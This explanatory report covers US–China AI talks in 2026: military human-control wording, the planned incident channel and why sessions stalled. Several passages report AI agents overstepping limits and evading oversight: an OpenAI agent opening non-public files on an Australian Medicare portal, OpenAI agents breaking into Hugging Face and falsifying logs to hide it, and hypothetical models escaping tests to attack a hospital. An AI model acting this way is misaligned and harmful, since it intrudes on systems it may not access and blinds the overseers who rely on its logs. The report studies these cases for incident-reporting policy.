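| Version | An officer approves the whole operation | An officer approves each strike |
|---|---|---|
| A human is involved in any military decision that AI makes | Probably not enough, since the drones choose each target alone | Enough |
| AI is not autonomous in major military actions | Unclear: the operation had approval, but the individual strikes did not | Enough |
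| No major operation begins without a human involved | Enough | Enough |
| AI remains under human control (the Chinese wording) | Unclear: it may depend on whether she can call the drones back | Probably enough |

Approving each strike would often be safer, but an officer who does so may exercise less judgment over the operation than one who spent an hour on the plan. Suppose the software finds a new vehicle every 30 seconds. The officer would have half a minute to examine each image and would get through all 200 in 100 minutes. If the first 50 recommendations looked right, he might stop checking them carefully. Kitsch Liao has warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, and his warning applies here even though a human approves every strike.

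The word "major" is also open to interpretation. An attack on 200 vehicles probably counts as a major operation and a strike on one vehicle probably doesn't, but an army could describe the larger attack as 200 small actions and claim that the limit on "major" ones did not apply. Defensive systems are another difficult case, because a ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Each shot is small, but a mistaken one could hit an airliner or start a larger fight.

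Udinmwen points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. To answer the second question, they would need to specify which decisions require a person's approval, how much time and information that person must have, and whether that person can stop an attack already under way. Liao told VOA that there are also too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price."

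Even if the text were precise, each side would find it hard to check whether the other was complying. The 200 wrecked vehicles would look the same whichever officer had been in charge. The evidence would be in the drones' software and the records of who approved what. An army would be very reluctant to show either to a rival.

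## What has been agreed since the talks resumed in 2026?

Between May and November 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to open a channel for AI incidents and to talk again in November. Senior officials met in New York on 20 September to discuss AI. By early December, neither government had published a readout of another session or announced that the channel was working.

### Why the talks came back

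In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from public release to keep it from hackers, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The model also alarmed the White House. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss its possible effects on cybersecurity and national security, according to Outlook India's *White House Chief Of Staff Meets Anthropic CEO Over New AI Technology*.

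A criminal group with such a model could attack computer systems in either country, so Washington and Beijing had a reason to discuss the risk despite their rivalry. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these ...".

The timing and Bessent's remark suggest that Mythos helped to bring the talks back, though it probably wasn't the only reason. Trump and Xi also agreed in Beijing to build what the White House called "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and a dialogue on AI suited that aim. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump felt freer to approve the discussions because he was confident that the United States was ahead in AI (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

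The two governments were at odds over AI at the time. TAG24 reports that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, and that Beijing had stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded company that made an AI agent.

### From May to September

In May, the two governments agreed only to hold talks. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, five days after Bessent's interview. Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only informally, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes. Neither government announced a date, an agenda or a delegation.

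Chinese and American specialists could therefore only guess what the dialogue would cover. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing expected a broader agenda than in 2024, possibly including the effect of AI on youth employment. He suggested discussing advanced chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The analysis from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

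Reuters reported in July that the two sides planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. They had not set the dates, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 4 September, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the preparations, that the talks would take place in mid-September and cover AI safety risks, with Bessent leading the American side. *中美近期将举行人工智能对话* (2026), from 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, relays that report.

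China said very little in public. When reporters asked on 7 September whether the talks would happen, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the two sides were "in communication" on AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

### The New York session

Bessent and He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the meeting would help prepare for the presidents' summit. Bessent told reporters that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and AI, and that the two sides would meet again. He gave no further details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

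Officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to a later report, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The incident channel in the September statements therefore seems to have begun as an American proposal, although China may have had similar ideas.

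Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong called the meeting the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. He said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

US and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. The New York session was the first on AI run by the trade teams, and the first known formal one since Trump returned to office. The meeting also covered tariffs, two new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Neither side has said how much of the meeting was spent on AI.

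### The September statements

Trump did not want the summit to produce new rules. He wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed China's position was the same. Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The two positions differed slightly, but both allowed for a dialogue that imposed no limits.

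The White House published the American account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September, Washington time. About four hours later, Xinhua published the Chinese account as a list of eight points, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). It released an official English version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), that evening, Beijing time. AI is the seventh of the eight points.

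| Subject | American fact sheet | Chinese list (English version) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
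| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | Both countries agree to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passages. Apart from the name of the technology, they match the Chinese ones so closely that officials almost certainly agreed on the wording together. The accounts the two governments published after Geneva had little in common. The September texts are better evidence of an agreement because each government published the same commitments under its own name.

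The commitments are modest. An exchange of views obliges neither government to change anything, and "risks and benefits" could cover nearly any subject related to AI. Neither the Chinese list nor the American passages on AI include an agenda, a schedule after November or named leaders for the dialogue.

The clearest disagreement was over what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry thus politely accepted that Americans would use the term, without promising that China would. China kept calling the technology AI, so the White House's claim that both countries had agreed to switch looks overstated.

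In the American text the dialogue is already "established", while in the Chinese text the two sides have only agreed to establish it. This may be only a choice of verb, but it affects how people count the sessions, because if the dialogue already existed, New York could have been its first meeting. Both governments' use of the word "next" supports that reading. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Mao did not correct the premise that it had yet to meet, and told the reporter to ask the Chinese department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a brief report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

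Her answer also suggests that the foreign ministry, which had led for China in Geneva, was not running the new dialogue, though she may only have been avoiding the question.

The two governments also still disagreed about international rules. After the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Xi still wanted the United Nations to take a leading role. Talks between just the two governments let them postpone that argument, provided that neither tries to turn the talks into a wider set of rules.

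The last item on China's list is an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China did not place this under the AI dialogue, and nothing in the list indicates that the memorandum would cover AI.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, a week before he left for China. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

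ChinaTechNews.com reports that he also expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and ways to keep human judgment in command.

Such an exchange could be practical. Suppose testers in each country want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network. They have to decide which tasks to use, how long the model may keep trying, whether to switch off its safeguards first, and what result would make it too dangerous to release. American and Chinese testers could compare these decisions without sharing the model or its scores.

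The testing Bessent described would be more specific than the exchange of views announced in September. But he was describing what he expected, and China had not mentioned testing in its list of eight points. His remarks wouldn't oblige either country to test every advanced model, or to hold back one that performed badly. Reports of the speech don't make clear whether government officials or company engineers would take part.

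According to ChinaTechNews.com, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has him saying that they were establishing it. By either account, the channel was not ready more than six weeks after the summit. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it.

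### What happened to the November session?

The only specific date for the session comes from the Taiwanese newspaper udn. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published around 21 November, reports that the two sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November. According to the article, the trade teams were preparing for it through online and in-person meetings, and were discussing the agenda and who would attend.

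The date is plausible, since it falls within the promised month. But the newspaper doesn't cite an official or a document for the confirmation. It also reports that the two sides had agreed in September to hold the next round in the fourth quarter, whereas both governments had specified November. The article is therefore weak evidence even for the plan, and it can't show that the session took place because it appeared before the 27th.

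Bessent and He both sat in on the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the attendance list in udn's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, so they had an obvious chance to talk. Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated for safety reasons and would work on reasonable rules together. This was at least a change in his public position, since in September he had wanted to leave AI where it was. Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview the next day, but reports of the interview don't mention a separate session of the dialogue.

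In early December the South China Morning Post reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Post was covering a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese AI experts discussed safety cooperation with the United States. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that relayed the report, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. One of the experts at the forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said the two governments should put the incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on definitions and deciding which incidents they must report, which he evidently thought they had not yet done.

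No readout of a November session had come to light by early December, from either government. There are several possible reasons:

- The two sides may have postponed the session. The United States had tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, but there is no direct evidence that either event caused a delay.
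- Officials may have met privately, perhaps by video or at a lower level, and published nothing.
- One or both governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the American fact sheet this way in September. The Chinese-language text fits this reading less well, because it promises the next "dialogue" (对话) rather than the next "exchange".

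Past practice makes a secret meeting between Bessent and He on 27 November less likely, though still possible. Both governments published readouts the day after the Geneva session. Bessent spoke to reporters on the day of the New York meeting, and Chinese state media covered the AI discussion the next day. If they had met on 27 November, one government would probably have mentioned it within a week or so.

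That is a reason to doubt that a senior session took place on that date, but not to conclude that the talks failed. A postponed session can still happen, and one held quietly may have gone well. The presidents were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami later in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, and either government could use that meeting to announce a new date or describe a session already held.

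## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

For an incident channel to work, the two governments need a telephone line between Washington and Beijing, but they also have to agree on which events to report, and companies have to tell their own governments when one happens. Someone on each side must also know what to send and what to do with the messages they receive. By early December 2026, the two governments had published almost none of these arrangements.

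### The parts of a channel

The channel would first need a definition of an incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused. The event must endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and attacks clearly attributable to a state.

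The governments would also need to set a threshold for how serious an incident must be to report. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that reads private files without permission but damages nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many trivial messages, but with a very high one, staff might wait years for a real message.

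Private companies run most frontier models, so a government may know about an incident only if a company reports it. In their Project Syndicate essay *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin consider this the most urgent problem. No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills such as the AI Incident Reporting Act have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't oblige them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and can't enforce them.

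California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York's law gives companies about 72 hours to report, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. But a report to a state government might not reach the federal officials who talk to China.

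GCSP adds that Chinese rules require rapid reporting of serious incidents. But a report is useful only if someone can assess it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the Slovenian newspaper Delo's translation of the Lee and Hedlin essay, describes authority spread across several Chinese agencies, some of which are short of technical skill. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes, which have no power to demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal logs.

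Outsiders can't easily judge how much Chinese companies tell their government. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks from their products. These figures measure public disclosure, so Beijing may know much more than the companies publish.

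Each government also needs contact points with staff on duty. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. They wrote this soon after Trump's May visit to Beijing, before trade officials took charge of the dialogue. The US Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team seem unlikely to have engineers on call at night, so the governments may need to run the channel through different agencies from the ones that negotiated it.

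The last two parts are a message format and a rule for the receiver. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and starts breaking into a Shanghai hospital's computers. The first message should include the internet addresses the attack is coming from, the systems it is targeting, when it began, and whether the company can stop it. The sender can explain the cause later.

The European Union's code of practice for AI companies separates early facts from later analysis in a similar way. According to a summary by Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. This is a useful list for the two governments to copy,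 but even a two-day deadline would be far too slow for the hospital.

When the message reaches Beijing, the officer on duty must know whom to wake, whether to ask the hospital to disconnect its computers and how soon to reply. The officer may also have to tell the Chinese military that the intrusion appears to be an accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should learn of it quickly.

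Very little is public about how the channel the two governments agreed to in September would work. The only hints about how serious an incident would have to be to be reported come from the American side. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the original US proposal covered threats to national security, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents".

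| Part | What the two governments had made public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition | None; the September texts mention "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" without defining them |
| Threshold | Only the American phrases "serious" and a threat to national security |
| Duty on companies | Nothing specific to the channel |
| Contact points | No agency or person |
| Message format | Nothing |
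| What the receiver does next | Nothing |

The Free Press Journal reported that Gong Ke called for shared definitions in early December. His call suggests that the governments have not settled more in private, though they may have.

### An OpenAI agent on an Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent entered the portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual records.

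Australia isn't part of the US–China channel, which the two presidents had not yet agreed to set up. Even if the portal had been Chinese and the channel had been ready since the spring, it would have carried nothing for most of the summer, and perhaps nothing at all.

Until August, the American government would have had nothing to send, because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. The company went between 44 and 74 days without knowing, depending on when in August it found out.

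OpenAI then knew about the incident for 10 to 40 days before it told the Australian government. In the Chinese version of the case, even with staff at both ends of the channel throughout this period, American officials could have sent a warning only if OpenAI had told them, and no federal rule required it to.

Even if US officials had received a prompt report, they might not have passed it on to Beijing. Under Triolo's test, they would have warned Beijing because an agent had entered a system without permission. Under Chan's test, they probably would not have, because the agent had caused no serious harm. Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably exclude the case too, because the incident did not require an urgent, large-scale response.

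The most useful change would have been a federal duty to report such an intrusion soon after discovering it. With a 72-hour deadline, like New York's, the US government would have learned of it between 7 and 37 days before 10 September. A second rule, requiring the US government to tell China about any intrusion into a Chinese government system, would then have meant the warning was sent through the channel.

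Neither rule would have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the intrusion, which was the longer of the two gaps regardless of the exact date in August. To shorten it, companies have to watch their agents more closely. The European code includes a duty to track incidents through media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report them. Checking a company's own logs may not be enough, because the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

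### What the American and Soviet channels carried

The United States and the Soviet Union took 24 years to build comparable arrangements for nuclear weapons. They began with a hotline between their leaders, then agreed on what to report, and only later opened permanent offices to handle the messages.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when ordinary diplomatic communication was dangerously slow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner and could only hope he would go straight to the Western Union office.

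The hotline carried written messages between the US and Soviet leaders, who could use it for any emergency. They used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, among other crises. Most crisis communications are classified, so nobody outside government can count every use, but the known uses were occasional. Operators kept the line ready by sending test messages around the clock.

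In the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, each government promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owned the weapon also had to try to make it safe. Each side had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. There is no well-known case of either government using the accident clause for a real incident. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, which could also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

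In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres' permanent staff sent messages in set formats about missile launches and, later, about weapons covered by arms treaties. They handled far more traffic than the Washington–Moscow hotline. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The American centre has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying this arrangement for an AI channel, but with a technical official as deputy.

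The centres are the better model for reporting AI incidents, because most incidents will probably be too minor or too technical for a president. Routine messages also keep the staff in practice and confirm that the other side is responding. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges on the AI channel for this reason. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose making notification part of a standing dialogue in which the two governments also agree on definitions, share routine information and review incidents afterwards.

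### Why American calls to China have gone unanswered

The United States and China already have two publicly known crisis lines: a hotline between their capitals from 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries from 2008. Neither has been reliable in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls also went unanswered in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot.

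The military line stayed silent during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and an American fighter shot it down. Setting up a call also requires 48 hours' notice. The line has been useful at least once. Ruhl notes that in 2020, after American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack, the top American general, Mark Milley, reportedly used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

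In 2023, China's defence ministry said it had refused a call from the American defence secretary because the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had not created the "proper atmosphere" for dialogue. On this view, defence chiefs should talk only if the other side has behaved acceptably, whereas American officials wanted the line most when relations were bad.

At a security conference in Singapore that June, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said the best way to avoid military incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory. Chinese officials and scholars are often said to have compared a crisis line to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. China may therefore believe that a line that makes American patrols safer also helps them continue.

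American analysts are less sympathetic to this behaviour. Elmgren and Koh see China's silence in 2022 as part of a wider show of displeasure, since it cancelled several military dialogues at the same time.

The argument about patrols doesn't apply well to AI accidents. A Chinese hospital under attack from a runaway American model would want the warning, whatever Beijing thought of American behaviour elsewhere. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says that either side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that channels should stay open even while the two countries compete. The argument about atmosphere could still apply, for example if an incident came just after new American sanctions.

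Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because military contacts are especially likely to stop when relations worsen. That would help, but the calls that failed in 1999 and 2001 were made on the line between the capitals, not the military one. A written system might help more, because a duty officer can read a warning and pass it on before the leadership has decided how to respond, while a telephone call fails if nobody senior is willing to answer it.

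The two militaries have meanwhile returned to the subject, and their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. The two sides were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which China had announced in September. Progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

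The military line would matter if an armed drone malfunctioned, though the report of the November meeting doesn't mention AI. Ruhl gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell China quickly that nobody had ordered the drone's actions. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels for such cases.

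### Objections to sending a warning

A warning can expose the sender's weaknesses. For example, if an American company reported that its agent had escaped from a test environment, China would learn that the company's safeguards had failed and perhaps how. The sender can limit this by reporting only what the receiver needs to protect itself. In the hospital case, China needs the attacking addresses but not the model or an explanation of how it escaped. EconoTimes reports that Chan has said cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

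The case for reporting an incident is strongest when it has already affected the other country, which will probably notice something anyway. The case is much weaker when a company has contained an incident at home, because its government would be revealing a failure that the rival might never have discovered. The two sides would therefore be wise to begin with incidents that affect the other country.

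A warning can also be false. The company may have misread its own logs, or a government may blame a deliberate intrusion on a runaway agent to avoid retaliation. The receiver should check the message against its own systems before acting. If the hospital's computers show no traffic from the listed addresses, the Chinese officer can ask for more information. This check can confirm that an intrusion happened, but not that it was an accident. Even so, the channel can gain time to investigate.

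Governments may also hesitate to report incidents for fear of blame. A government that reports an incident admits that a model from its own country caused harm, and the other government could use that admission to justify sanctions or embarrass it. Chinese officials have reason to worry about this. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports. Elmgren and Koh propose making notification voluntary and restricting messages to technical facts, with no discussion of who was responsible. The governments could also promise not to quote the messages in public.

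Such a promise would be hard to enforce, and a government can't forget what it has learned. China may prefer to stay silent after a very serious incident. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* cites China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that it would withhold information. American companies have their own reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits and lost customers, and in most cases no federal law would require them to disclose an incident. A government is more likely to send a warning if it expects the other side to discover the incident anyway, because it can at least explain that the harm was an accident.

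## Why have the sessions so far produced so little?

By early December 2026 the two governments had held two known sessions on AI, in Geneva and New York. Geneva ended without an agreement, and neither side had visibly carried out what it agreed after New York. People who took part in the talks or studied them give six main explanations:

- the delegations don't match;
- China ties AI safety to American chip controls;
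- the weaker side suspects that limits would keep it weak;
- each side keeps its own systems secret;
- governments suspend talks to send a political message;
- leaders want a summit result more than a working process.

The dispute over chips and the lack of work between summits are the main reasons the sessions have produced so little. Secrecy and the fear of being stuck in second place help explain why the two governments aren't close to agreeing on limits, but not why they haven't taken easier steps, such as naming the people who would respond to a warning.

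### How other US–China talks have fared

The two governments have also held talks on several other dangers, which help test explanations for why the AI talks have produced so little. An explanation is less convincing if it applied equally to talks that succeeded.

| Subject | Interruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at sea (from 1998) | China cancelled meetings in August 2022; they resumed in April 2024 | Regular meetings between officers, most recently in November 2026 |
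| Hacking (from 2013) | China suspended the working group in May 2014 | A pledge in 2015 against stealing commercial secrets |
| Climate (from 2013) | China suspended talks in August 2022; they resumed that November | A joint statement in November 2023 covering renewable energy and methane |
| Fentanyl | China suspended cooperation in August 2022; the presidents revived it in November 2023 | A working group, and Chinese controls on more of the drug's ingredients |
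| Nuclear weapons (November 2023) | China suspended talks in July 2024 | No agreement |

The hacking talks had the worst start but recovered. The working group first met in July 2013 and collapsed ten months later, when the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the summer of 2015, the Obama administration prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi was due in Washington that September and sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate. The two presidents then agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

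The pledge had some effect, though how much is unclear. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

The day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, American officials made a small concession to revive cooperation on fentanyl. As China wanted, they took a police forensic institute off a list of organisations that American companies may not freely supply. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, Karman Lucero calls the later crackdown on Chinese fentanyl factories a relatively successful example of cooperation.

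The talks on safety at sea have lasted longest. They are based on a 1998 agreement between the two defence ministries, signed a few years after a tense encounter between an American aircraft carrier and a Chinese submarine. The Korea Times reports that Chinese naval officers hosted American officers in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that ship and aircraft operators discussed how to avoid unsafe encounters. These meetings have not prevented such encounters. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, although the meetings were suspended for part of that time.

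The talks that produced something covered narrow subjects on which each government could act alone without revealing secrets. China could order its hackers to stop, restrict a chemical or tell its pilots to keep their distance. In most of these cases China also had something definite to gain or avoid, such as sanctions, a trade restriction or a collision. The two governments did not need to trust each other, since the hacking pledge came 16 months after China had walked out of talks.

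The nuclear talks are a contrasting case that fits the same pattern, though five cases can't prove a rule. The United States wanted to learn about China's arsenal, one of China's most closely guarded secrets, and had little to offer in return.

### Did the wrong people attend?

Former American officials often blame how little the Geneva talks produced on China's decision to send diplomats to meet American specialists. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agree that this mismatch drew the discussion toward politics and trade.

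According to Lucero, China might have chosen diplomats because its leaders considered such talks too important to leave to technical experts or anyone else who didn't answer directly to them. Since the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, few Chinese executives or experts have been willing to contradict national policy. Engineers might therefore have said little more than the diplomats did.

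The nuclear talks of November 2023 are a good test of whether well-matched delegations help. Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, who ran the equivalent bureau at the State Department. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) reports that the two sides issued no joint statement and that a senior American official complained of learning nothing new. The Chinese side had apparently hoped for a sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor, but saw none.

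The hacking agreement also suggests that a negotiator's authority to make a deal can matter more than technical expertise. Meng, a party politician, had that authority but no known technical expertise.

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the party's highest committee, and worried that he would make the dialogue political. Instead, He Lifeng met Bessent in New York. The two men were closer in role than the delegation leaders in Geneva had been, and within a week both governments had published almost identical wording on AI. Their similar roles may have helped, although officials were also working toward a summit.

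A poor match would matter more if the two sides began comparing how they test models, as Bessent has proposed. A vice premier can approve such an exchange but can't explain how a laboratory checks whether a model will help someone attack a power grid. Participants told The Economist that even the unofficial talks often lacked the technical experts needed for real progress.

### Why China distrusts limits

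Chinese distrust of arms control begins with the argument that when the leading country proposes that both sides stop building a weapon, the proposal helps that country whether or not the weaker one accepts. If both stop where they are, the leader stays ahead. If they let inspectors in, the weaker country loses more, because its safety depends partly on the stronger one not knowing exactly what it has or where. If the weaker country refuses, the leader can call it irresponsible.

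The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, studied a decade of Chinese writing on nuclear weapons and found this view widespread. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. China then had an estimated 200 or so warheads in its stockpile, and the United States had about 3,800. Many Chinese analysts thought Washington wanted to blame China for the collapse of the US–Russian treaty.

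The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in a Chinese military newspaper that the withdrawal was "entirely logical" because the United States kept only the treaties that served its interests.

History adds to the suspicion. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could lock their country into a lower rank. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

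Chinese experts apply similar reasoning to AI. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that many in China see a strategy of containment behind American talk of AI security. Xiao traces this suspicion to a change in Washington, where officials once described AI as a general-purpose technology and later as a matter of national security. On this view, the US government may be sincere when it proposes to discuss dangerous AI, but it has also said it intends to win the AI race.

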